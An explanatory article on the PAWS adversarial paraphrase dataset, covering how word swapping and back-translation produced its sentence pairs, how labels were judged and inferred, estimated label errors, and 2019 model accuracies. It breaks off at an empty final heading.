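# PAWS and similar adversarial paraphrase test sets: how word swapping and back-translation build them, and how much phrasing they cover

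## Paraphrase identification, shared words and minimal pairs

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) is a dataset of 108,463 pairs of English sentences, each labeled as having the same meaning or not. The sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, so comparing vocabulary does little to help a program tell whether they mean the same thing. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) made the pairs at Google by swapping words within a sentence or by translating a sentence into German and back, and then had people check and label the results. Human translators have since put some of the pairs into six more languages, and researchers have used the translated pairs to test large language models.

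PAWS tests paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. The answer is yes or no, and the usual score is accuracy, the percentage of pairs a system labels correctly.

Paraphrase identification has practical uses. Quora, a question-and-answer website, wants a single page for each distinct question, so that readers find all the answers in one place. In the company's own example, reproduced in Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release*, someone who asks for "the most populous state in the USA" should reach the same page as someone who asks which state has the most people. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) mentions two other uses, semantic search (finding documents by meaning instead of by keyword) and tracing reused text. A summarising program can use it to drop a sentence that repeats an earlier one in other words, and a grading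 program can use it to compare a student's answer with a model answer. Plagiarism detection may be the most pressing use. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison of fifteen common plagiarism detectors in which most failed to detect paraphrased text.

### Strict and loose senses of "paraphrase"

Researchers have no agreed definition of a paraphrase. In the strict sense, two sentences are paraphrases only if their meanings are identical. Logicians express this as entailment in both directions: if either sentence is true, the other must be true too. Bhagat and Hovy point out in *What Is a Paraphrase?* (2013) that linguists mostly require only approximately the same meaning. In their example, a school says its buses "seat 40 students each". Replacing "seat" with "accommodate" keeps the meaning. "Cram in" adds a complaint and "might accommodate"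 adds doubt, but Bhagat and Hovy accept both as quasi-paraphrases.

They list 25 kinds of rewording that produce quasi-paraphrases, including synonyms, changes from active to passive, and substitutions that depend on world knowledge. To check the list, they applied nearly every kind to real sentences and asked two annotators whether the results were paraphrases. The annotators accepted 95% of the synonym substitutions, 70% of the changes of tense, and 70% of the rewordings that replace an action with its likely outcome. One rewording of this last kind turns "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" into "Google bought YouTube", which no strict definition of paraphrase would allow. The percentages are rough because each kind had only ten sentences, but they show how far people's judgments of paraphrase can differ from logical equivalence.

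Researchers also use the term "paraphrase" loosely. Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* and found 25 different tasks called paraphrasing. Some, like text simplification, require the meaning to stay the same, while others, like rewriting an image caption for a new context, only require it to stay similar. Datasets seldom specify which standard applies. A system that consistently applies a strict standard will lose points on a dataset with loose labels, even if it represents every sentence correctly.

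### Two older datasets

Before PAWS, researchers tested paraphrase identification in English mainly on two collections. The older is the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), which Dolan and Brockett (2005) describe in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*. People rarely set out to write paraphrases, so Dolan and Brockett turned to news reports of the same event, where paraphrases occur naturally.

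The researchers started with 13.1 million sentence pairs from 32,408 clusters of news articles gathered from the web over two years. They kept pairs in which each sentence had 5 to 40 words, the shorter sentence was at least two-thirds as long as the longer, and the two shared at least three words. To exclude the many pairs that differed only by a typing error or an editor's small change, they listed the distinct words in each sentence, counted the insertions and deletions needed to turn one list into the other, and removed pairs that needed fewer than eight. They also required that the author of each article be known. These filters left 49,375 pairs.

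A statistical classifier, trained on 10,000 other hand-labelled pairs, then picked 20,574 likely paraphrases. Dolan and Brockett set it to pick too many because they wanted near-misses as negative examples. They drew 5,801 of these pairs at random and gave them to two human judges, with a third to settle disagreements. The judges accepted 3,900 pairs, or 67%, as "semantically equivalent".

The judges used a loose standard because, according to Dolan and Brockett, a strict one would have left only pairs of nearly identical strings. One sentence in an accepted pair often contains a detail that the other lacks. For example, judges following the instructions would accept a pair in which one sentence reports that US scientists had sequenced the genome of the organism that causes Sudden Oak Death, and the other omits their nationality but names the institute and the day of the announcement. The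 two judges agreed on 84% of pairs, and attempts to give them more precise rules mostly lowered agreement. Some of the labels are open to dispute because they depend so much on individual judgment.

Quora Question Pairs, or QQP, is about seventy times larger. Quora released it in 2017 with more than 400,000 pairs of questions from its site, each labeled as duplicates or not. The Center for Data Innovation gives a typical duplicate: one user asks "Should I learn Python or Java first?", and another asks which of the two languages to start with if forced to pick. Two questions count as duplicates if the people asking them want to know the same thing, which suits a website trying to merge pages.

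Quora's first sample contained far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so the company added negative examples, partly from pairs that its site listed as "related questions", which share a topic but differ in meaning. Quora also warned, in the statement on Baselight, that the questions are not representative of those people ask on the site.

MRPC and QQP gained standing when *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) included them as the paraphrase tasks in a benchmark of nine English tasks with a public leaderboard. The benchmark was meant to measure general language understanding by averaging a system's scores over all nine tasks.

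### What word counts leave out

Zhang and colleagues explain the weakness of such data with three phrases. Phrase (1) is "Flights from New York to Florida". Phrase (2), "Flights to Florida from NYC", shortens the city's name and changes the order. Phrase (3), "Flights from Florida to New York", reverses the trip.

A traveller would treat (1) and (2) as the same request and (3) as a different one. A bag-of-words representation keeps only the word counts of each phrase and discards the word order.

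| Word | (1) | (2) | (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| flights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| from | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| to | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Florida | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| York | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| NYC | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The columns for (1) and (3) are identical. Lexical overlap is the share of words that two sentences have in common. It can be computed in several ways, and Zhang and colleagues use the cosine of the two columns of counts. They multiply the counts word by word, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two columns, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. The result runs from 0, for no shared words, to 1, for the same words in the same proportions. Phrases (1) and (2) share four words, which gives 4/√(6 × 5), or about 0.73. Phrases (1) and (3) score exactly 1, so a program that ranks candidates by lexical overlap will rank the flight in the wrong direction above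 the correct one.

Phrases (1) and (3) also form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small, controlled respect. Here only the two place names are swapped, so if a system labels the pair incorrectly, we know fairly precisely what it has missed. The method has a longer history in tests of grammar. As *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) recounts, Marvin and Linzen brought it to the systematic testing of language models in 2018, and the BLiMP collection later extended it to 67,000 pairs. In those tests only one sentence is grammatical, and the model passes if it assigns that sentence a higher probability. In a paraphrase test both sentences are well formed. The second is a foil, close in wording to the first but different in meaning, and the system has to report the difference.

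QQP contains very few foils of this sort. By Zhang and colleagues' count, only about 1,000 of its 400,000 pairs contain the same words the same number of times, and only 20% of those, or some 200 pairs, are non-paraphrases. A system that labels all of the roughly 1,000 pairs "same" would be wrong on those 200, which would lower its accuracy on the whole dataset by 0.05 percentage points. Training on QQP therefore does little to correct this fault, and nobody would notice it from the overall score.

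Word overlap is a good guide on the rest of QQP too. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple model that compares two questions only by their single words and adjacent word pairs. It reached 83.2% accuracy on QQP's test questions. BERT, a Google language model trained first on a corpus of over three billion words and then on QQP, reached 90.5%. The gap is modest for such different models, and both can fail on the same foil. They labelled "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" as paraphrases.

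MRPC does not solve this problem because of how Dolan and Brockett filtered it. Two sentences with the same vocabulary have identical word lists, so the rule requiring at least eight insertions and deletions excludes every pair like (1) and (3). The sentences also had to share three words, which excluded paraphrases with no words in common, and the average lexical overlap in the corpus is a fairly high 0.7. Dolan and Brockett regretted excluding those paraphrases, which they called in many ways "the most interesting of all".

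Shared words still influence models developed after 2019. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, examined the vectors, or lists of numbers, that models use to represent sentences internally. Each test used an original sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a foil with much the same wording as the original. A model succeeds if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the vector for the foil. The study tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, two families of open models, and two models trained specifically to place sentences of similar meaning close together.

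Those specialised models were almost perfect when the foil changed a name or another entity. They struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. The flights example changes a relation. This is evidence about stored representations, which matter for search and clustering. It does not show how often a model would be wrong if asked directly whether two sentences mean the same thing, because the model can then use more than the distance between two vectors.

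### Finding a fault and estimating ability

Ordinary test data can hide a system's reliance on a shortcut. An adversarial test set is designed to expose this reliance, using examples on which a known or suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. For paraphrase identification, the set includes many non-paraphrases with high word overlap, alongside real paraphrases with equally high overlap, so that overlap no longer predicts the label.

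Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, trace special-purpose tests, or "challenge sets", back to the 1990s, especially in machine translation, and contrast them with tests drawn from ordinary text. Ordinary text preserves the natural frequencies of words and constructions, so a score on it estimates how a system does in the average case, and rare constructions barely affect it. Challenge sets don't preserve those frequencies, but they let researchers control what each example tests.

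If a test consisted entirely of pairs like (1) and (3), a low score would be strong evidence that a system ignores word order. It would not show how often the system makes mistakes in use, because that depends on how often such pairs occur, and in QQP they hardly ever do. A high score would not show that the system can connect "NYC" with "New York", because no pair in the test requires it.

Wang and colleagues kept benchmarking separate from analysis in GLUE. Alongside the nine scored tasks, they supplied a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, which they wrote by making small edits to existing sentences so that the wording of each pair stayed close. They said the set was for analysing errors and comparing models, not for use as a benchmark, and that they did not expect performance on it to reflect overall performance or success in applications.

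The line between diagnosis and general ability is less clear with PAWS. In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues present it as a diagnostic measure of sensitivity to word order and sentence structure, but they also make a claim about general ability, that training on PAWS makes models "more robust to real world examples". Later users have gone further. Michail and colleagues describe PAWS-X, the multilingual version, as a widely used measure of how well large language models understand language.

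This use can be defended on the grounds that the alternatives are not neutral samples either. Quora disclaimed any resemblance between QQP and the questions its users ask, and the filters used to build MRPC affected which pairs it contains. In 2014, *On Paraphrase Identification Corpora*, by Rus, Banjade and Lintean, recommended ways to bring a wider range of linguistic phenomena into future paraphrase datasets. Adversarial sets add something the older ones lacked, but Michail and colleagues suspect that the adversarial method itself restricts the variety of wording, since a pair that must keep nearly all its words can be rephrased in few ways. This leaves open whether a test built to expose one weakness can also show how well a model recognises paraphrases in general.

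## How the PAWS pairs were made

Zhang and colleagues define a PAWS pair as two sentences with high lexical overlap but different word order. They swapped words in sentences from both QQP and Wikipedia, but translated only the Wikipedia sentences into German and back. After people judged the pairs, the researchers used rules to combine some of them into new pairs. Each step affects which wording differences a PAWS score can reflect.

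### Swapping words within a sentence

Most random swaps produce nonsense. Swapping "flights" and "Florida" in "flights from New York to Florida", for example, gives "Florida from New York to flights". No large collection of good swaps existed to train a program on, so Zhang and colleagues combined grammatical tags with a language model, a program that estimates how probable a sequence of words is.

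A tagger first labels each word with its part of speech, such as noun or adjective. A second program then identifies the names of people, places and organisations. If its confidence in a name is above 95%, the name's tag replaces the part of speech, so "New York" becomes a single unit tagged as a location. The sequence of tags serves as a template. The sentence's own words and phrases then refill the template, each used once and only in a slot that has its tag. The new sentence contains exactly the same words as the source, so their lexical overlap is 1.

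If the tagger labels both "from" and "to" as prepositions, the template for the flights example is noun, preposition, location, preposition, location. "Flights" can go only in the first slot. The two prepositions can go in either order, and so can the two locations, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 fillings.

| Filling | Meaning compared with the source |
|---|---|
| flights from New York to Florida | the source itself |
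| flights from Florida to New York | different |
| flights to New York from Florida | different |
| flights to Florida from New York | same |

Swapping only the places reverses the trip, and so does swapping only the prepositions. Swapping both restores the original meaning. Some part-of-speech tag sets give "to" its own tag. With those, the method could swap only the places, so it could not produce the paraphrase.

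Longer sentences have far more fillings. A sentence of 12 different words, with four nouns and two each of verbs, adjectives, prepositions and determiners, has 4! × 2⁴ = 384. Without the template, the same words could be arranged in 479 million orders. Zhang and colleagues accepted the template because it narrows the possibilities this much, even though their aim was only to keep the same words.

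To find a good way to fill the slots without scoring every combination, the program uses beam search, working from left to right. After filling each slot, it ranks the unfinished sentences by their probability under the language model, which was trained on a billion words of text, and keeps the top 100. According to Zhang and colleagues, a width of 100 gives nearly the best possible result in most cases.

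At the end of the search the program takes the highest-scoring sentence other than the source. Call the source s and the new sentence s′. The program keeps the pair if

LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3.0

where LM is the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives to the whole sentence. If a source scores −40, for example, a new sentence at −42 passes and one at −44 fails. Assuming natural logarithms, a difference of 3 is a factor of about 20, so the new sentence can be up to 20 times less probable than its source. Zhang and colleagues chose the value by hand, as a compromise between the quality of the sentences and the number of sources that yield a pair.

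Each source yields at most one pair, so only one of the three new flight phrases could be kept. It would probably be "flights from Florida to New York", which differs in meaning from the source, because English speakers usually name the origin before the destination. The language model scores how natural a sentence sounds, regardless of whether it keeps the meaning. In another published example, "Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder and gets punched" becomes a sentence in which Tom looks over Jerry's shoulder and gets punched.

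Early runs produced many pairs that only reordered a list, turning "A and B" into "B and A". To make the pairs more varied, Zhang and colleagues wrote rules that removed 99% of these reorderings. This also removed many paraphrases, since reordering a list seldom changes a sentence's meaning.

Only about 3% of the candidate sentences passed these automatic filters. The rest had no valid rearrangement, or their best rearrangement scored too low. The filters left 16,280 pairs from Quora and 50,000 from Wikipedia, which at that rate implies about 540,000 questions and 1.7 million Wikipedia sentences at the start. The source sentences in these pairs are unusual because each has at least two parts of the same grammatical type that can be swapped so that the sentence still reads naturally.

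### Translating into German and back

Swapping alone produced mostly non-paraphrases. In a preliminary trial, Zhang and colleagues got about one paraphrase for every four non-paraphrases. In the final human judgments, 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs differed in meaning. A program that always answered "different" would therefore be right on 88% of those Wikipedia pairs. The researchers needed paraphrases that shared as many words as the swapped pairs did, so they generated them by back-translation.

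Zhang and colleagues use one system to translate an English sentence into German and keep the five best translations. A second system translates each of those back into English and again keeps the best five, which gives up to 25 candidates, including duplicates. Both sentences of a swapped pair can go through this process. They chose German because it led to more reordering than the other languages they considered, and because the translations were good.

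Two measures then determine which candidates to keep. One is the cosine of the word counts, the earlier measure of lexical overlap, which must be at least 0.9. In one published example, "Erikson formed the rock band Spooner with two fellow musicians" comes back with "founded" in place of "formed". Nine of the sentence's ten different words remain, so the cosine is 9/√(10 × 10) = 0.9, just enough to pass. The flight phrases with "New York" and "NYC" score 0.73 and would fail. Zhang and colleagues call 0.9 a relaxed threshold, since swapped pairs always score 1, and say that it brought in more varied data.

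The other measure, the inversion rate, shows how much the word order has changed. The program links each word in one sentence to the same word in the other. If a word occurs several times, the program links its first occurrence to the first, its second to the second, and ignores any left over. Two links cross if their words appear in one order in the first sentence and in the opposite order in the second. The inversion rate is the fraction of all pairs of links that cross.

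The phrases "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights to Florida from New York" share six words, so they have six links, which form 6 × 5/2 = 15 pairs. "From", "New" and "York" each come before "to" and "Florida" in the first phrase and after them in the second, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 crossings and an inversion rate of 6/15 = 0.4. The paper's example also has six links, but nine of the 15 pairs cross, so its rate is 9/15 = 0.6.

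Zhang and colleagues applied this rate leniently, sampling the back-translations so that at least half of the pairs had a rate above 0.02. Sentences in the Wikipedia part average about 21 words and punctuation marks. If all 21 have links, there are 210 pairs of links, and moving one word past five others creates five crossings, which is enough to exceed 0.02. The remaining pairs, up to half, need no reordering. The researchers wanted a mixture of reordered sentences and sentences with replaced words. They present the Erikson pair as a typical product of the method, although its inversion rate is 0 and it therefore does not fit their own definition of a PAWS pair.

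Back-translation produced 26,897 pairs after filtering, and people judged 25,521 of them (94.9%) to be paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues applied it only to Wikipedia, because the Quora pairs were already less unbalanced and the translation systems, trained on other kinds of text, handled questions badly. The Quora part of PAWS therefore consists entirely of swaps.

### Human checks

The swapped sentences went through two rounds of human review. In the first, annotators saw each new sentence without its source and accepted, fixed or rejected it. Most fixes were small, such as changing "a apple" to "an apple". In the second round, five people judged each remaining pair as paraphrases or not. Zhang and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer to match the labels in QQP, and each answer took about 24 seconds.

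| Swapped pairs | Quora | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Entering human review | 16,280 | 50,000 |
| Accepted unchanged | 10,699 | 39,903 |
| Fixed | 3,626 | 7,387 |
| Rejected | 1,955 | 2,710 |
| Judged for meaning | 14,325 | 47,290 |
| of which paraphrases | 4,693 | 5,725 |
| of which non-paraphrases | 9,632 | 41,565 |
| Kept, with four or five judges agreeing | 12,665 | 43,647 |

The paper's text gives a first-round pass rate of 88% in both domains. That matches Quora, where 14,325 of 16,280 pairs went on to the second round, but for Wikipedia the table gives 47,290 of 50,000, or nearly 95%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the labels, but the 88% figure understates the quality of the generated Wikipedia sentences.

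Some annotators corrected a swapped sentence by restoring its original word order, which they could do without seeing the source. This produced pairs of identical sentences. Zhang and colleagues removed these pairs from the development and test data but kept them in the training data, where they make up about 8% of the corpus. A model trained without them tended to give identical sentences a low similarity score, because so many of its training pairs were nearly identical but differed in meaning.

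The judges mostly agreed. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of answers that matched the majority answer for the pair, and found 92.0% for Quora and 94.7% for Wikipedia. The lowest possible score is 60%, since at least three of five people must agree on a yes-or-no question, and five people guessing at random would average about 69%. Both results are well above that, which supports the researchers' view that the answers were usually obvious.

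Zhang and colleagues then kept only the pairs on which at least four of the five judges agreed. This removed 1,660 Quora pairs and 3,643 Wikipedia pairs, and raised agreement to 95.8% and 97.5%. Part of that rise is automatic, because no remaining pair can score below 80%. In one excluded pair, the first question is why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second reverses the centuries. Three judges called the questions different and two called them the same. Both answers are reasonable. The difference between two things is the same from either side, but a person asking why B differs from A may want an explanation of B. The filter makes the labels more reliable by removing cases like this, where the answer depends on how strictly the reader defines a paraphrase. They released the disputed pairs separately and did not use them in their experiments.

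Back-translated pairs also received five judgments of meaning, with 94.8% agreement, but they were not checked for fluency. Zhang and colleagues considered that check unnecessary because neural translation produces fluent sentences. Users may easily miss this exception because Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for PAWS* describes all pairs in the main Wikipedia part as having human judgments on both meaning and fluency.

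Some broken sentences still ended up in PAWS. For *PAWS-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) hired professional translators to put 4,000 of the Wikipedia pairs into other languages. The translators left slightly under 2% of the pairs untranslated, mostly because a sentence was incomplete or ambiguous. Two such sentences are "It said that Easipower was" and "Park Green took over No", which Yang and colleagues attribute to the way PAWS was generated. The 2% figure underestimates the share of flawed pairs if translators did their best with sentences that were odd but complete.

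Yang and colleagues also examined 32 test pairs that their best model had labelled incorrectly in every language. Most were hard or highly ambiguous, and some had wrong labels or faulty sentences. In one faulty sentence, a man "probably comes 'title'", while in the other sentence of the pair he probably received the title of "comes", a Latin word for a count. In another pair, Thomas Wright Hill marries Sarah Lea in one sentence, but the other reads "Sarah married Lea Thomas Wright Hill", which moves the bride's surname to the groom. The dataset labels these two sentences as paraphrases, which is right only if the reader guesses what the writer meant instead of taking the words literally.

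### Labels inferred by rule

At this stage, the Wikipedia data consisted of swapped pairs, which were mostly non-paraphrases, and back-translated pairs, which were mostly paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues combined the two sets to create more pairs and balance the labels more evenly. Let s1 be a source sentence, s2 its swapped version, and s1′ a back-translation of s1. People had already labeled s1 with s2 and s1 with s1′. Pairing s2 with s1′ creates a new pair, whose label follows from those two labels.

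| s1 and s2 | s1 and s1′ | Inferred label for s2 and s1′ |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | same |
| different | same | different |
| same | different | different |
| different | different | none, so the pair is left out |

In the flights example, s1 is "flights from New York to Florida", s2 is "flights from Florida to New York", and s1′ could be "flights to Florida from New York". Since s1 has the same meaning as s1′ but not s2, it follows that s2 and s1′ differ in meaning, which is correct.

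When both human labels are "different", they don't determine whether s1′ and s2 mean the same thing. If a faulty translation turned s1 into "flights to New York from Florida", the result would differ from s1 but mean the same as s2. If the translation instead changed Florida to Georgia, the result would differ from both. When the swapped sentence also has a back-translation, s2′, the same reasoning gives labels for s2′ with s1 and for s2′ with s1′.

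The new pairs combine both kinds of change. One non-paraphrase that Yang and colleagues reproduce begins with "in order to defeat Slovak, Derek must become a vampire attacker". In its partner, Derek must defeat a vampire assassin in order to become Slovak. "Defeat" and "become" are swapped, as in word swapping, and "assassin" replaces "attacker", as in back-translation. Eleven of the twelve words match, so the cosine is 11/12, or about 0.92.

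Non-paraphrases like the one about Derek also make one shortcut less reliable. If the Wikipedia part had only swaps and back-translations, the two sentences in nearly every non-paraphrase pair would contain the same words the same number of times, while many paraphrase pairs would have a replaced word. A model could then do well without the intended skill by treating a new word as a sign that the meaning was the same. Such an accidental regularity is an artefact.

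The rules depend on sameness of meaning being transitive, which means that if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. The rule for "same" applies this directly. The rule for "different" follows from it. If s1 matches s1′ and differs from s2, then s2 and s1′ must also differ, because if they matched, s2 would match s1 too, which contradicts the human label.

The assumption is sound for strict paraphrases, because if two sentences are each true in exactly the same circumstances as a third, they are true in the same circumstances as each other. It is less safe for looser paraphrases, because small differences can add up from one paraphrase to the next.

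In *A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection in Short Texts*, Shakeel, Karim and Khan (2019) faced the same problem when they used chains of labels to enlarge paraphrase datasets. They accepted that every sentence is a paraphrase of itself and that order within a pair doesn't matter, but they considered transitivity a strong assumption, especially for informal text. Their method therefore has a setting that limits the number of sentences between the two ends of a chain. They also agree with Zhang and colleagues that two "different" labels in a row don't determine whether the first and last sentences are paraphrases.

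Many QQP questions appear in several pairs, so the labels can be checked against each other. In *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2020) linked all questions that people had labelled as duplicates into chains, then looked for pairs that were connected by a chain but labelled as different. They found 90, treated the "different" labels as mistakes, and reversed them.

Some of the ninety conflicts were plainly mistakes in the human labels. In one pair, the only difference was that one question used "color" and the other "colour". But "When do people usually get married?" and "Why do people get married?" are different questions, so the human label was right and the chain was wrong, presumably because somebody had accepted a loose match along the way. Ninety conflicts among more than 400,000 pairs is very few, although a conflict can only show up where people judged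 both the chain and its two ends.

PAWS is less exposed to this drift than QQP. Its chains have only one or two sentences between the ends, and its judges compared pairs with nearly identical wording, so loose matches were less likely. An error in one human label can still spread, because the rules use each label to infer others.

The paper does not give the number of inferred labels, but a minimum can be calculated from its counts. The main Wikipedia part has 65,401 pairs. People judged 26,897 back-translated pairs, and 13,250 of the swapped pairs that passed the agreement filter had a matching back-translation. Even if all 40,147 of these pairs are in the final set, at least 25,254 others (39%) must have inferred labels. Zhang and Yang (2019) nonetheless describe all the English pairs as "human-labeled" in *Releasing PAWS and PAWS-X*, Google's announcement of the dataset. That is true only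 in the sense that every inferred label derives from human ones.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough independent estimate of how many PAWS labels are wrong. The researchers took 160 PAWS pairs from TRUE, a benchmark that combines eleven datasets, and had two large language models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, label them. The models' combined answer disagreed with the original label on 36 pairs. Two of the researchers judged those 36 without seeing either label and decided that 10 of the original labels were wrong. That is an error rate of 6.2%, the lowest of the four datasets they examined. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate that at least 3.0% of the labels in the full set are wrong.

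One published example of an error in PAWS is a pair labeled as paraphrases in which the source sentence mentions a man born "with his twin Charles" and the other says he was born "with his twin father Charles". The different date format and the phrase "child of twelve of Robbins" in the second sentence suggest back-translation. A fluency check might have caught the error.

The 6.2% could be too low, because Nahum and colleagues did not re-examine the 124 pairs on which the models agreed with the original label, and so missed any mistakes that the models and the label shared. It could also be too high. TRUE tests only whether the second text is consistent with the first, so a sentence that leaves out a detail can pass without being a strict paraphrase. Some of the ten "errors" could come from the change from testing for paraphrase to testing for consistency. The sample is also too small to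 show whether inferred labels are worse than direct ones.

### The parts of the finished dataset

PAWS has three labelled parts.

| Part | Training | Development | Test | Total | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 11,988 | 677 | none | 12,665 | 31.3% |
| Wikipedia, main | 49,401 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 65,401 | 44.2% |
| Wikipedia, swaps only | 30,397 | none | none | 30,397 | 9.6% |
| All | 91,786 | 8,677 | 8,000 | 108,463 | |

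Model builders use the development pairs to check a model while they are still adjusting it, and the test pairs for the final score. In the main Wikipedia part, Zhang and colleagues kept each source sentence in only one of the training, development and test sets, so a model is not trained on the source of a test pair. They also shuffled the order of the sentences within each pair so that position would not reveal which one was the original.

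The Quora part has no test set because only 677 of its pairs came from the portions of QQP set aside for development and testing. Researchers report scores on those 677 pairs instead. Quora's licence prevents Google from distributing the sentences, so users have to download QQP and rebuild the pairs with a script. The main Wikipedia part is easier to obtain and has a test set.

The swaps-only part contains the Wikipedia pairs for which no back-translation was available. People judged all of them, but fewer than one in ten were paraphrases, so including them would have unbalanced the main part. Zhang and colleagues offer them as extra training data instead. Some published counts combine the swaps-only and main parts, which is why Zhang and Yang list 79,798 Wikipedia training pairs rather than the 49,401 in the PAWS paper.

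PAWS also includes a much larger set of about 656,000 Wikipedia pairs that nobody judged. Zhang and colleagues treated every swap as a non-paraphrase and every back-translation as a paraphrase, then combined the pairs by the same rules. Both assumptions sometimes fail. In the smaller set, human judges found that about 12% of the Wikipedia swaps kept their meaning and about 5% of the back-translations lost it. Zhang and colleagues used the larger set only for a first round of training, followed by training on the human-judged data.

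## What models scored on PAWS and what the scores show

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues tested six models on PAWS to see whether models trained on ordinary paraphrase data could label its pairs correctly, and whether training on PAWS would help. Far stronger models have since replaced all six, but their scores are still useful for judging what the test measures.

### The 2019 experiments

The bag-of-words model, the simplest of the six, labels two sentences as paraphrases if the cosine similarity of their representations is above 0.5. The BiLSTM model also uses cosine similarity, but it processes each sentence in both directions, so its representation of a word depends on the words around it. ESIM starts from a BiLSTM and adds layers that compare the two sentences in more detail. DecAtt matches the words of one sentence with those of the other, without representing their order. DIIN and BERT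 use context and also compare words across the two sentences.

Zhang and colleagues trained each model on QQP alone, and then on QQP plus the 11,988 training pairs from the Quora part of PAWS. BERT had already been trained on general text, so this further training on one task was fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent, with PAWS accuracy measured on the 677 development pairs of the Quora part.

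| Model | Trained on QQP, tested on QQP | Trained on QQP, tested on PAWS | Trained on QQP and PAWS, tested on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

A high score on QQP did not predict a high score on PAWS. ESIM had the second-lowest score on QQP but the highest on PAWS, while BERT scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS. Adding PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's PAWS score to 85.0% and left its QQP score at 90.5%, but it raised the bag-of-words model's PAWS score by only one point.

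On the Wikipedia part, Zhang and colleagues trained the models on the main training set, then repeated the experiment, first training the models on the 656,000 pairs that nobody had judged. They also built a version of DecAtt that takes its word representations from a BiLSTM.

| Model | Main training set only | Unjudged pairs first |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| DecAtt | 57.1 | 55.8 |
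| ESIM | 67.2 | 81.9 |
| DecAtt with BiLSTM | 68.6 | 88.8 |
| BiLSTM | 71.1 | 80.8 |
| DIIN | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| BERT | 90.4 | 91.9 |

BERT and DIIN often failed on different pairs. Of the 687 test pairs that BERT mislabelled, DIIN got 280 right, although it has about 590,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and BERT has over 100 million. Both models missed the other 407, which are 5.1% of the test set. Nahum and colleagues estimated from a small sample that about 6% of PAWS labels are wrong, so some of those 407 pairs probably have wrong labels. If that estimate holds for the test set, a system that judged every pair correctly would score about 94%, only two points above BERT.

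### Scores from constant answers

A useful model has to beat a program that gives the same answer to every pair, since such a program needs no knowledge of language. In the Wikipedia part, 44.2% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "different" is right on the other 55.8%. The bag-of-words model also scored 55.8%, as did DecAtt when its training started with the unjudged pairs. Neither model did better than that program, though the matching scores don't prove that either always gave the same answer.

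For the Quora part, Zhang and colleagues report that 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases, but this figure covers the training and development pairs together. The share among the 677 development pairs follows from a result in Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*. Their own bag-of-words model, trained on QQP, had an accuracy of 28.21% on these pairs and an F1 score of 44.01%. F1 combines precision, the share of "same" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of paraphrases that the model finds:

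F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that labels every pair a paraphrase has a recall of 1, and its precision and accuracy both equal p, the share of pairs that are paraphrases. Its F1 is then 2p/(1 + p). With p = 0.2821, F1 is 0.4401, exactly the reported score. The model therefore almost certainly labeled every pair a paraphrase, and 191 of the 677 pairs are paraphrases. Labeling every pair "not a paraphrase" would be correct for the other 486, an accuracy of 71.8%.

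BiLSTM, ESIM and DecAtt gained between 23 and 34 points from PAWS training, but all three still scored below the 71.8% that a model would get by answering "different" for every pair. BERT gained 51.5 points, 38.3 of which it could have gained by switching to that constant answer. The remaining 13.2 points are a real improvement, because BERT's error rate fell to 15.0%, about half the constant answer's 28.2%.

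Zhang and colleagues also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC). This measure ranks the pairs by how strongly the model favours "same" and calculates precision and recall at each point in the ranking, so it doesn't depend on the model's cutoff between "same" and "different". A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the share of pairs that are paraphrases, which is 28.2% here.

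After training on QQP alone, the six models had AUC scores between 26.3% and 37.9%, so their rankings of PAWS pairs were close to random and a different cut-off would not have helped much. Training on PAWS raised BERT to 83.1% and DIIN to 77.8%. Both had reached 74% with the first 6,000 PAWS pairs and were still improving at the end of the training set. BiLSTM, ESIM and DecAtt ended between 48% and 52%, so they had learned something about the pairs, although always giving the same answer would have been more accurate. The bag-of-words model stayed at the random level, at 27.3%.

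### Word order and sentence structure

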